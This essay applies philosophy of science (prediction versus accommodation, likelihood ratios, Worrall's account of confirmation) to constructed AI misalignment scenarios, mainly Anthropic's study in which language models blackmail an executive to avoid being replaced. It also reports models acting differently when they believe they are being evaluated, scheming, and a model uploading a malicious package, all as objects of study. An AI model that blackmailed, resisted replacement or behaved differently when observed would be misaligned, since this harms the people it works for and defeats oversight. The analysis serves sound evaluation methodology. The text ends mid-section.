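# Use-novelty, tuning and double-counting in constructed misalignment scenarios

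## Constructed misalignment scenarios, tuned models and what counts as evidence

A constructed scenario is an artificial situation that researchers write to see whether a language model will do something harmful or unauthorized. It usually consists of text that gives the model a role, a task, some emails or documents, and sometimes a set of tools. The target behavior is the act the researchers are trying to bring out, such as blackmail or covert sabotage. Researchers do this work because they worry about misalignment, meaning that an AI system might act against the intentions of the people who build and use it.

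Researchers often rewrite a scenario several times before the target behavior appears. Scientists sometimes adjust a theory or computer model in a similar way until it fits the data, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether the same data can then count as evidence for the adjusted theory or model. Much of the recent debate concerns climate models.

### The blackmail scenario and its revisions

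Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, produced the best-known constructed scenario in 2025. A language model plays "Alex," an agent that oversees a fictional firm's email and can send messages without human approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. The emails show that the firm is adopting a global strategy and will replace Alex that day with a system that supports the new strategy. They also show that Kyle Johnson, the executive behind the replacement, is having an affair. The instructions don't mention blackmail. Anthropic ran a text version of this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario's wording while testing it on two of its own models. It knew of no case of such blackmail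 in real use.

A version is one fixed wording and set-up of a scenario, and any revision produces a new version. The search is the whole process of trying versions until the target behavior appears, including the failed attempts.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments at the UK government's AI Security Institute and ran them on 23 language models. In their first implementations they typically saw no cases of the unsanctioned behavior they wanted to study, so they changed the environments to elicit it. Even then, many pairings of model and environment produced none. They believe that other researchers doing this kind of work commonly have the same problem and respond in the same way.

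Developers train their models to avoid misaligned acts, and Anthropic found that the models preferred ethical means to their goals when the scenario left any open. Small samples can also miss rare acts. If a model would commit the act in one run out of 1,000, a batch of 100 runs will contain no instance of it about nine times in ten, since 0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90. Finding no instances therefore does not show that the behavior is absent. To observe it, the researcher can pay for many thousands more runs or, more cheaply, rewrite the scenario to make the act more likely.

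Software can now help write scenarios. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used two stages of a tool called Bloom, one to analyze a description of the behavior under study and one to draft varied scenarios around it. Some of its test conversations also include an escalating message that the model receives only if it has already started to give in, so those tests adapt to the model during the run.

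How much the rewriting matters depends on what one wants to conclude. Järviniemi and colleagues accept it for red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, where the aim is to show that the safeguards can be beaten, but they hold that it undermines any valid analysis of the nature of misalignment. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), from the same institute, are more critical in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They argue that a scenario crafted to encourage an unethical act shows that a model can produce the act, but reveals relatively little about the model's tendency to do so or how common the act would be in the real world. They compare the model to an accomplished actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster gives no clue to how he treats his friends. This is a strong criticism of reading the 96% figure as a forecast, but it doesn't refute the more modest finding that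 the behavior can occur without an instruction to produce it.

### Free parameters in climate models

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and the oceans into a three-dimensional grid and uses equations from physics to calculate, step by step, how air, water and heat move through it. The grid points in the atmosphere lie roughly 100 kilometers apart. Clouds, rain and many other processes happen at smaller scales, so modelers represent them with simplified formulas, which contain numbers that theory does not settle. Modelers look for the values of these free parameters that best fit the observations, a step they call tuning or calibration. A prominent example is the cooling effect of aerosols, small airborne particles, many of them from industry, that reflect sunlight and change the properties of clouds. The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013) explain in *Climate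 Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that scientists know little about the physics and chemistry of these effects, so it is standard practice to infer the size of the cooling from data about past climate, above all the temperature record.

In its sixth assessment the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated the net effect of aerosols since 1750 at −1.3 watts per square meter, with a range from −2.0 to −0.6. The strong end of that range is more than three times the weak end. *Energy Budget Constraints on the Time History of Aerosol Forcing* infers the effect by requiring a simple model of the Earth's energy balance to match the observed surface warming and the heat the oceans have absorbed. Its estimate is −1.1, with a range from −1.8 to −0.5.

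Past temperatures can determine the size of the aerosol effect only if some other part of the model is reasonably secure. In an invented example, the record shows 1.0 °C of warming. A model in which greenhouse gases cause 1.4 °C will match it if aerosols cancel 0.4 °C, and a model in which greenhouse gases cause 1.9 °C will match it equally well if aerosols cancel 0.9 °C. But the two models predict different temperatures for a future with cleaner air and more carbon dioxide. They are instances of one model family. A family is a general model with its parameters open, and an instance has every parameter fixed. When a family has this much freedom, it is easy to find an instance that matches the temperature record well.

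According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* entry, a common view is that observations used to tune a model cannot also be used to evaluate it. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, quote the same view from the IPCC's fifth assessment: "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation." They call this the intuitive position but reject it as a general rule.

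Constructed scenarios are only partly like tuned climate models. A climate modeler adjusts the model until it matches a fixed temperature record. A scenario writer usually starts with a hypothesis, such as that a threat of replacement can lead a language model to blackmail, and changes the experiment until the results fit, so each revision produces new data. In both cases someone made adjustments to get the match, and a reader who sees only the final version may not know how many it took.

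### Confirmation and the likelihood ratio

Philosophers say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, however slightly, whereas in everyday speech confirmation is close to proof. Steele and Werndl call the philosophers' sense incremental confirmation and distinguish it from absolute confirmation, in which confidence in the hypothesis passes some threshold. For example, a positive screening test for a very rare disease incrementally confirms that the patient has the disease, even if the patient is still very likely to be healthy.

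The strength of the evidence lies in the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. In odds form, for hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$:

$$\frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid E)}{\Pr(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_1)}{\Pr(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(H_1)}{\Pr(H_2)}$$

Multiplying the odds before the evidence (the last fraction) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the evidence (the left side). A likelihood ratio above 1 favors $H_1$, a ratio below 1 favors $H_2$, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

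In a simplified example, a researcher writes a scenario once and never revises it, and only two hypotheses about the language model are possible. If the model is prone to blackmail, it blackmails in 40% of runs, and if it is not, in 5%. The researcher runs the scenario once and the model blackmails. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8.

How probable a reader should now think the prone hypothesis is depends on the probability they gave it before. A reader who gave it 1% began with odds of 1 to 99 and now has odds of 8 to 99, or about 7.5%, so the hypothesis is much more probable than before but still improbable. A reader who began at 50% now has odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. The evidence confirms the hypothesis to the same degree for both readers, who can agree on the ratio of 8 and still disagree about whether the hypothesis is probably true.

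Now suppose the scenario is so heavy-handed that either kind of model would resort to blackmail in 90% of runs. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.90 = 1, so the run cannot help decide between the two hypotheses, however chilling the transcript is. A result is evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the rival hypothesis were true.

If the researcher runs the original scenario again and the model blackmails a second time, the two ratios multiply to 8 × 8 = 64, and the reader who began at 1% arrives at about 39%. Counting the first run twice would also give 39%, but no new evidence would justify it. Steele and Werndl condemn this bookkeeping error as firmly as anyone. The dispute about double-counting concerns something else.

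### Prediction, accommodation and two intuitions

In the older usage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prediction versus Accommodation*, a theory predicts a consequence if nobody had verified that consequence when the theory was constructed, and accommodates it if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that predicted evidence supports a theory more strongly than accommodated evidence does.

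Dates make a poor criterion, since it seems odd that the strength of a theory should depend on when someone took a measurement. Later philosophers therefore asked whether the theorist had used the data. Data are use-novel for a theory if nobody built or tuned the theory to fit them, even if they were already known. The usual example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers knew about its peculiar drift before Einstein developed general relativity, but on one account he did not use it in constructing the theory, so it could count as a novel success. For a constructed scenario, use-novel data might come from running the final version on a language model that was not used in revising it.

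Double-counting, in the disputed sense, means using the same data both to tune a model and to confirm it. The debate over it rests on two intuitions, each supported by a good example.

The intuition against double-counting is that a fit is easy to get by adjustment. In the nineteenth century William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. In 1984 the philosopher Ronald Giere argued that if a modeler built the known facts into a hypothesis, those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their agreement with it is no evidence that it is true. Patrick Maher illustrates the idea with two people predicting coin flips. A reciter watches 99 flips, repeats the random-looking sequence and adds that flip 100 will be heads. A forecaster writes down all 100 results before the first flip, also ending in heads, and the first 99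 come out exactly as written. Both now assert the same sequence and have the same 99 observations, yet most people would trust the forecaster much more about the last flip. The reciter was certain to match the first 99 flips whether he knew anything or not. Someone guessing a fair coin's flips in advance would have a 1 in $2^{99}$ chance of getting all 99 right, so the forecaster probably has some way of knowing the results.

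The opposing intuition is that scientists in every field learn by adjusting their models to data. John Stuart Mill, arguing against Whewell, thought that successful predictions were likely to impress "the ignorant vulgar" but deserved no special weight from scientists. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportion. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, returning each one before the next draw, and finds that 620 are black. She proposes that about 62% of the tickets are black, give or take three percentage points. She chose this hypothesis to fit the data, yet by ordinary statistical standards the same data support it very well. According to Howson, Giere's argument fails here because the draws could easily have come out differently and led her to a different hypothesis. Steele and Werndl add that a ban on calibration would forbid scientists to refine their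 models in response to observation, which is common practice in all areas of science.

Howson's example holds only when the urn and the method of drawing are not in question and a single number is unknown. Maher's reciter case has no such background, since nothing ties the first 99 flips to the hundredth. A tuned climate model falls between the two, because much of its physics is secure but some of its numbers can't be derived. It is harder to say where a constructed scenario falls.

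Suppose a research team tries twenty versions of an email scenario and sees no blackmail. In the twenty-first it adds a deadline and removes the option of appealing to the board, and the language model blackmails in most runs. If a fit obtained by adjustment is weak evidence, this result is worth little, because the team would have kept revising until some version worked. But the team has also learned something it did not know after version twenty, that this model will blackmail under these conditions. It learned this by changing the set-up in light of the last result, as experimenters in every field do.

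## Stating the claim and reconstructing how the scenario was revised

The team whose twenty-first version produced blackmail could claim that the language model is able to blackmail someone without being instructed to, that the model blackmails often, that it does so to protect itself, or that it will blackmail people who use it at work. The twenty failed versions barely weaken the claim about ability, but they make the claim about use at work very hard to support. Anyone judging the result should therefore establish which claim the team is making before looking at the revisions.

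### Existence, frequency, cause and deployment claims

An existence claim is the claim that a behavior can occur at all. In the blackmail study, the claim is that in at least one situation a language model will blackmail a person without being told to. The rival hypothesis is that no such situation exists. If the rival were true, a run with genuine blackmail could not happen, so a single such run refutes it, whether it came from the first version of the scenario or the five-hundredth. The likelihood ratio has a zero in its denominator however many versions failed. The later *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more behaviors of this kind, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

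A long search can still produce false positives when the transcripts are scored. Researchers usually use a second language model, the judge, to decide which transcripts contain the target behavior. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one transcript in 1,000 as blackmail. A search through 200 versions with 100 runs each yields 20,000 transcripts, so about 20 will be wrongly flagged even if the model never blackmailed anyone. Reading the flagged transcripts removes most of these errors. Revisions that change what the claim means are harder to deal with. Each revision that closes off another option, or hints more strongly at what the agent ought to do, brings the scenario closer to an instruction, and at some point researchers can no longer claim that nobody told the model to do it.

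A frequency claim gives the rate of a behavior in a stated class of situations, so its meaning depends heavily on the class. Claude Opus 4's 96% is the rate across repeated runs of one version of the scenario. With 96 cases in 100 runs, a standard 95% interval is about 90% to 98%. Trying other versions first does not widen that interval if the researchers settled on this version before doing the 100 runs. If they kept it because of those runs, 96% is probably a little too high, because a version is more likely to be kept when its runs happen to show the behavior unusually often.

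Most readers want a rate for a wider class, such as all email agents that learn they will be replaced. The tuned version is a poor guide to that rate because the researchers kept it for its high rate rather than drawing it at random from the class, and a small addition can change the rate a lot. Anthropic added a notice asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and it blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs. It stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time, and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It gave no verdict in the other 13.8%, so its overall blackmail rate must lie between about 16% and 30%, depending on what it did in those runs. Without the notice, the rate was 96% when the agent's assigned goal conflicted with the firm's plans and 86% when it did not.

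A cause claim is about why the behavior occurs. The model might be trying to keep itself running, pursuing its assigned goal too zealously, or finishing a story the way such stories usually go. Revision makes a cause claim much harder to support. Researchers keep details that raised the rate when added, so the final version contains many of them and a reader cannot tell which ones matter. Removing one detail is a sensible test, but a set-up tuned to a high rate will tend to give a lower one after almost any change. Anthropic concluded that threats to the model and conflicts over goals caused the blackmail, because no model blackmailed in control versions that had neither. It left the motive open, and suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. Its later research on the question still started from several plausible hypotheses.

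A deployment claim is that the behavior will occur in ordinary use. If $s$ stands for the various situations in which people use a model, the chance of the behavior in a randomly chosen case is

$$\Pr(\text{behavior}) = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(\text{behavior} \mid s)$$

A constructed scenario gives one value of $\Pr(\text{behavior} \mid s)$, for a situation $s$ that is very rare in real life. Revising the scenario raises that value, but usually by adding coincidences, which make the situation even rarer. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that any of its exact scenarios would occur in the real world. Running the tuned version a thousand more times would not show how common the behavior is in real use, because that also depends on how often people put their agents in similar situations.

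Evidence for a deployment claim has to come largely from real events. Anthropic knew of no real case in 2025, but it has since examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was on the real internet. The incident is relevant to whether Claude models ever do harm outside a simulation, but it cannot be used to estimate how often an office agent would blackmail its employer.

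### Contrived scenarios as tests of a safeguard

People who defend contrived scenarios are mostly defending an existence claim, that the model misbehaves in at least one situation. Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they want the training to hold in strange situations as well as ordinary ones. A contrived scenario tests that training the way a locksmith hired to attack a safe tests the safe. If he opens it on the three-hundredth attempt, the owner learns that it can be opened, and the 299 failures show how hard that was without casting doubt on the result.

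In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi recounts an exchange about the blackmail study between Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work." Hubinger answered that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic situation, and that the study is an existence proof of a clear failure of training. The failure also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user words a forbidden request to get past the model's refusals, because nobody in the blackmail scenario asks for blackmail.

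Language models first learn to predict how a text continues, and Hubinger said that the blackmail set-up exploits the model's tendency to continue a situation as its context implies. An affair, a deadline and a machine about to be switched off make a familiar opening for a blackmail story. Anthropic listed a similar caveat, that its prompts placed many important facts side by side and may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown early in a play should go off later. Hubinger did not treat this as an excuse, because an employer needs an agent that can really send email to refrain from blackmail even when the emails it reads set up such a story.

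His remark does weaken one kind of claim about what caused the behavior. If the context steers the model toward blackmail, the transcripts are poor evidence that the model has a standing drive to preserve itself, because a model without one could produce the same text. The existence claim is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the model's motives.

How much a reader learns from an existence proof depends on what they already believed. A reader who thought that safety training had ruled out uninstructed blackmail has to give that belief up. Nostalgebraist already thought that Claude will go along with almost anything, and the result changes little for readers who share that view. Nostalgebraist then revised the scenario in the opposite direction from Anthropic, bringing it closer to real use and removing features that gave Claude legitimate grounds for worry. Claude Opus 4 still often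 behaved strategically to preserve itself, which nostalgebraist found much more alarming than the original result. The test was informal, but the direction of the revisions counts in its favor. They removed things that could have produced or excused the behavior, so the search was not selecting for misbehavior as Anthropic's was.

### The critique of scheming research

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird," and observers took such combinations as evidence of real language. Nobody had worked out how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who began as an enthusiast, documented every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers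 were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Scenario writers also prompt the behavior they are looking for, but they do so knowingly and can therefore record how they did it.

Summerfield and colleagues object that the evidence is often anecdotal, that studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, that the theory behind them is weak or unclear, and that researchers describe the results in exaggerated terms. Their main example of an anecdote is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and deceived the worker to get past a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

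On controls, Summerfield and colleagues argue that "models sometimes behave imperfectly" is not a hypothesis, because randomness alone produces some imperfect behavior. They also suspect that the cover story is what makes many scenarios alarming. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better, and the model wavers between them. They consider this formally the same result as many reports of AI systems resisting shutdown, where the model has one instruction to finish its task and another to switch itself off. Nobody would call the dessert result an existential risk, so a researcher who believes that the threat of shutdown matters should show that the model behaves differently when the conflict is harmless.

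Summerfield and colleagues complain that researchers have not settled on a theory of what would distinguish scheming from following instructions. A scenario typically gives the model a goal and then describes an unethical way to achieve it. A model that acts unethically might be pursuing a goal of its own or doing what the text seems to ask. If scheming turns out to be a form of instruction-following, Summerfield and colleagues consider it much less worrying and would stop calling it scheming.

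Summerfield and colleagues concede that not all their criticisms apply to every paper. Their complaint about missing controls fits the blackmail study badly, since Anthropic did run control versions. Their complaint about anecdotes fits better, because the 100 runs per model all used one version of a situation the researchers had selected. As evidence about situations in general, that is still close to an anecdote. Summerfield and colleagues also report that Anthropic acknowledges in the study's supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

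The two sides are largely discussing different claims. Hubinger defends an existence claim, which Summerfield and colleagues grant. Their objections concern frequency, cause and deployment. The two sides disagree little about deployment, because Anthropic wrote that it did not expect such scenarios to be common for current models.

Their real disagreement is about what caused the harmful acts. Anthropic wrote that the acts emerged "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning," based on the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. Summerfield and colleagues answer that written reasoning may reflect only part of the process that produces an answer. A model playing a role can also write out that role's reasoning. The blackmail study cannot settle the question because its revisions favored versions in which the model blackmailed, whatever the cause, so the resulting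 transcripts would look much the same on either account.

Some researchers reply that a single anecdote is enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repeated observation can show which. They also reject the proposal to count any data as evidence of scheming because the stakes are high, since they think it encourages groupthink and damages the field's credibility. That seems right, because the severity of a possible harm doesn't make it more probable. Severity is still a good reason to take precautions, even against an improbable harm.

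### How the blackmail scenario took shape

Once the claim is clear, the next step is to find out how the scenario reached its final version. Anthropic's post about the study gives part of that history, and Aengus Lynch, who led the work, gave more in public remarks that thezvi quotes.

The researchers began with a demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a computer, taking screenshots, clicking a virtual mouse and working through the fictional firm's email. In some of these demonstrations the model handled routine messages normally and deflected a security threat. When it discovered the planned shutdown and the affair, it sent the executive a veiled threat. This setup was too cumbersome for hundreds of experiments on many models, so the researchers rebuilt the scenario as text. The new version also changed how the model learned the facts. In the demonstration it had to come across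 them by opening emails, while the text version presented them together in one document, along with some unrelated company messages.

The researchers then revised the text repeatedly to make harmful behavior more likely than a harmless response such as accepting the replacement. Anthropic gives three examples of the changes. The text implied that employees had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind, so honest persuasion looked hopeless. It implied that the chief executive and the rest of the board were temporarily out of reach, which ruled out an appeal. It also implied that the people next in line for the executive's job shared his beliefs, so getting him dismissed would not work as well as blackmail. Lynch also mentions an imminent deadline, which left no time to wait, and recalls that the team "had to make scenarios increasingly detailed."

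Anthropic had reasons for these changes besides raising the blackmail rate. With every other option closed, misaligned runs would mostly take one form, which is easier to count and to compare across models. That is a respectable aim for an experiment, but a rate measured when blackmail looks like the only effective option cannot show how often the model would have chosen blackmail with an ordinary range of options.

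The order of the changes is only partly known. The computer demonstration came first, followed by the text version, the rounds of revision, the run on 16 models, and then variants with a threat alone, a goal conflict alone or neither. Neither Anthropic's post nor Lynch's remarks give the order of the single changes within the rounds of revision or the rate after each one, so a reader can't tell whether the rate climbed gradually or jumped when one particular way out was removed. Some revision continued after the main run, when a small addition to the shared text raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from zero to 12%.

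Lynch said the search involved "hundreds of prompts." This is only an order of magnitude, and it is unclear what he counted as a prompt. Each one might be a substantially new version or the old one with a sentence changed, and some might be variants the team wrote to compare conditions. The uncertainty hardly matters for an existence claim, but it makes a large difference to any calculation of the strength of the evidence.

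The accounts also differ on which language model the researchers used while revising. Lynch said they had optimized the prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic names Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, and it charts Sonnet 3.5 separately. The difference is probably one of naming, because Anthropic originally released the model people call Sonnet 3.6 as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's post is more careful, so it is the better source. Claude Opus 4, which produced the famous 96%, therefore helped shape the scenario, and anyone looking for use-novel data in the study should exclude the results from both Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.6.

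Gaps like these make later disputes harder to resolve. After the study came out, someone tested the scenario without one line of the agent's instructions and suggested that the self-preserving behavior depended on that line. Lynch replied that the behavior persists without it. Both could be right if they tested different models or different versions of the scenario, and a table showing how often the behavior occurred in each version would probably have settled the matter quickly.

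### What a usable record contains

Anthropic published the code for its experiments, so anyone can rerun them, but this does not fill the gaps. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that open code makes only the final path reproducible. The published code leaves out the wordings, models and scoring rules that the researchers abandoned. Vaccaro is writing about behavioral experiments on AI systems in general, where each new trial takes seconds and costs cents. Researchers who work with language models therefore don't face the expense that limits a psychologist, who would have to recruit and pay participants for each of 300 versions of an experiment.

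Vaccaro also demonstrated how much unreported choices can matter, using the example of anchoring, the human tendency to let a first number pull later estimates toward it. Vaccaro combined nine language models with three kinds of system prompt, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for 2,430 combinations. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, results ranged from below zero to above 1.0. A researcher who reported one combination, or a few convenient ones, could conclude that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from the anchor.

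A record of the search can be short. The invented log below covers a team looking for blackmail by one language model.

| Version | Change | Runs | Judge instructions | Scored as blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First draft | 50 | A | 0 |
| 2 | Deadline added | 50 | A | 0 |
| 3 | Board made unreachable | 50 | A | 2 |
| 4 | Deadline removed | 50 | A | 3 |
| 5 | Failed attempts at persuasion added | 50 | A | 21 |
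| 5 | None, same transcripts scored again | The same 50 | B | 16 |
| 5 | None, new runs | 100 | B | 27 |

A paper that reported only the last line of the log would give only the 27% rate. The full log shows that adding or removing the deadline made no visible difference, and that the large jump came with the failed attempts at persuasion, which suggests where to look for the cause. It also shows that the rate fell from 32% in the runs that led the team to keep version 5 to 27% in fresh runs. Chance could easily produce that difference, but selection would also predict a drop. Finally, the log records each version that failed. Without those entries, a reader couldn't tell whether the model first misbehaved in the second version or only after 200.

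Researchers rarely publish a full revision history, but Järviniemi and colleagues report more than most. In some of their environments, they rewrote large parts or tried around a dozen modifications before the behavior appeared, while in others a couple of modifications were enough, so some results were harder to get than others. They also preregistered their research questions and listed where the final analysis departed from the plan. About 6% of their samples failed to complete. From the error messages, they traced over 95% of these failures to outside infrastructure. This check is useful because crashes that happen more often when a model misbehaves would distort the measured rate of misbehavior.

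The record should list each model's exact name and version number, with the date of use, because a provider can change a model's behavior without changing its name. Vaccaro recommends that researchers disclose every model they tested during development, including those missing from the final paper. They should also disclose their rules for leaving data out. In a more extreme scenario, where the model could let the executive die by canceling an emergency alert, Anthropic left out of the chart any model that canceled alerts in more than 1% of control runs. It stated this threshold and explained that the purpose was to filter out models that had misunderstood the scenario.

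The stopping rule is the condition under which the researchers agree to end the search. If they plan to continue until the behavior appears, they can only report that it appeared, unless they run out of money or patience first, whereas if they commit to stopping after 30 versions, they might have to report that the behavior appeared in none of them. Vaccaro's template allows a middle course, in which researchers register the rules for revision beforehand. For example, they will make one specified change if a pilot result falls below one threshold and a different change if it rises above another. For purely exploratory work, Vaccaro asks only that researchers label it as such. A dishonest team could still search widely and then register the version that worked, so the template includes a section on pilot testing, where the team would have to lie outright to hide the search.

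An auditing model writes or adapts some scenarios as it goes, so the auditor's instructions are also part of the version. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) made one setting less pressured by deleting the auditor's instruction to find misalignment and replacing its criteria for misaligned behavior with a note that the task was a benign evaluation. A reader who saw only the description of the task given to the tested model would not know that anything had changed. Version-control software makes it easy to keep a history of such changes. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, which rebuilt the blackmail scenario for a public collection of tests, arranged its change history so that others can separate Lynch's original code from later additions.

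Researchers also tune the judge that decides which transcripts count as blackmail. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 together with fixed rules that searched for particular strings of text. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 did not threaten the executive but wrote to his wife about the affair, posing as an automated alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed the affair to the whole staff. Both acts are harmful, but neither is strictly blackmail, because the model made no demand. A judge with looser instructions would count both as blackmail and report a higher rate.

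Järviniemi and colleagues ran sample evaluations, compared the judge's decisions with their own and clarified its instructions until misclassifications were rare. This is good practice, because a judge should agree with careful human readers. But it can introduce a bias if researchers look harder for one kind of mistake. A team disappointed by a low rate of harmful behavior may search the transcripts marked harmless for missed cases and never check the ones marked harmful. Each correction will then raise the rate. If researchers keep every version of the judge's instructions and rescore the old transcripts with the final version, readers can see how much of a rise came from the language model and how much from the scoring.

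## Worrall's rule that data used to build a theory cannot support it

Anyone judging the final version of a scenario needs a rule for how much the results that led the researchers to revise it are worth as evidence, even if a complete log shows which results those were. The strictest rule is that data never support a theory built to fit them. In *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006), the philosopher John Worrall defends a milder rule, that data used to build a theory can strongly support one version of it over the others but give no support to the general idea behind all the versions.

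### From new facts to unused facts

The rule grew out of attempts to tell science from pseudoscience. Karl Popper thought that followers of Freudian psychoanalysis could adjust their explanations afterward to cover anything that happened. He wanted to count a theory's successes only when they came from risky predictions, meaning predictions of events that people would not have expected without the theory. Imre Lakatos applied a similar demand to research programmes, which are series of theories that share a "hard core" of claims. When an observation conflicts with a programme, its supporters keep the core and adjust the assumptions around it. Lakatos considered the programme progressive if these adjustments led to the discovery of unexpected facts, and pseudoscientific to the extent that they predicted nothing new.

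Popper and Lakatos both had in mind facts that nobody knew when the theory was constructed. Worrall asks why an accident of timing should matter. Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in confirmation*, replies that this begs the question, because supporters of the timing rule have a reason for it, namely that nobody can adjust a theory to fit an unknown fact. He accepts a different objection, that the rule dismisses every fact known beforehand, even one that played no part in building the theory.

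In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact could count as novel if it was not part of the problem that the theory was meant to solve. The Mercury example is his. Michael Gardner later pointed out that Zahar had conflated this condition with another, that the fact was not used to build the theory. A fact can be part of the problem without the theorist fitting the theory to it. Later writers mostly adopted the condition about use.

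Douglas and Magnus (2013) note in *State of the field* that it is fairly easy to find out whether a measurement came after a theory, but harder to find out whether the theorist relied on it. Even the Mercury example is in doubt. Votsis mentions two letters in which Einstein wrote that he had considered Mercury's orbit when choosing between versions of his theory. Douglas and Magnus suggest that in unclear cases one can presume that the theorist used the data and give the theory whatever credit it deserves on that basis.

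Alan Musgrave raised a deeper problem in 1974. If two scientists arrive at the same theory and only one of them used a certain measurement to build it, the rule implies that the measurement supports the theory for the other scientist but not for the one who used it. Musgrave preferred to say that evidence supports a theory when the theory predicts it and the theory's best current rival does not. Worrall answers with the precession of the equinoxes, an effect of the slow turning of the Earth's axis, which Newton's physics and general relativity both predict well. By Musgrave's criterion, precession supported Newton's theory in 1900 and stopped doing so once Einstein proposed general relativity, although neither Newton's theory nor the Earth's motion had changed. Worrall thinks precession supports both theories and therefore doesn't help in choosing between them.

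### How a measurement supports one version of a theory

Worrall's own account starts from the fact that general theories usually leave some details open. In the nineteenth century, many physicists held that light consists of waves in an elastic medium. This theory implies that the yellow light of a sodium lamp has a wavelength but doesn't specify its value. Guessing values and testing them one at a time would be hopeless, so a physicist measures the wavelength.

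She can do this by shining the light through two narrow slits onto a screen, where it forms a pattern of bright and dark bands called fringes. Let $d$ be the distance between the slits, $D$ the distance to the screen and $X$ the distance from the central bright fringe to the next one. The wave theory then gives the wavelength as

$$\lambda = \frac{dX}{\sqrt{X^2 + D^2}}$$

Suppose the slits are 0.1 millimeters apart, the screen is one meter away and the next bright fringe is 5.9 millimeters from the center. The wavelength is then about 590 nanometers (billionths of a meter). The physicist now has a specific version of the wave theory, in which sodium light has that wavelength.

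For someone who already accepts the wave theory, this measurement nearly proves the 590-nanometer version. The theory and the data together entail that version, within the margin of error, and a wavelength of 500 or 700 nanometers would put the fringe in the wrong place. Worrall calls this conditional support, because it depends on the general theory being right.

This measurement gives someone who doubts that light is a wave no reason to change their mind. Whatever distance the physicist had measured, the equation would have given her a wavelength to match it. The version of the theory with that wavelength was certain to agree with the fringe, so the agreement can't show that the general theory is correct. It shows only which version to accept if one accepts the general theory.

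The finished version, however, has no number left to adjust for sodium light, so it makes definite predictions about other experiments. If the same light passes through a single slit 0.2 millimeters wide onto a screen one meter away, the first dark band should lie about 3 millimeters from the center. The band could easily have appeared somewhere else, so if it appears where the theory predicts, Worrall holds that this supports both the 590-nanometer version and the general idea that light is a wave. He calls this unconditional support.

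Let $T$ be the general theory, $T'$ the specific version and $e$ the evidence. The support is conditional if $T$ and $e$ together entail $T'$. It is unconditional if $T'$ entails $e$ and scientists can get from $T$ to $T'$ without using $e$.

Worrall argues that unconditional support should spread to the general theory because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a theory that was completely mistaken about light kept getting such results right. He admits that this is not much of a justification, but believes that no better one is available. He concludes only that the theory is "along the right lines," meaning that later theories will probably keep its structure. He is cautious because physicists later replaced the version of the wave theory with an elastic medium.

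### Fossils and planets

Worrall's clearest example of bad fitting is a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC, much as it is now. Fossils seem to be strong evidence against this belief. Following an argument by the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse, she replies that God made some rocks with patterns resembling skeletons and buried objects resembling bones. Her theory now entails exactly the fossils found so far, and she can revise it in the same way to fit any new ones.

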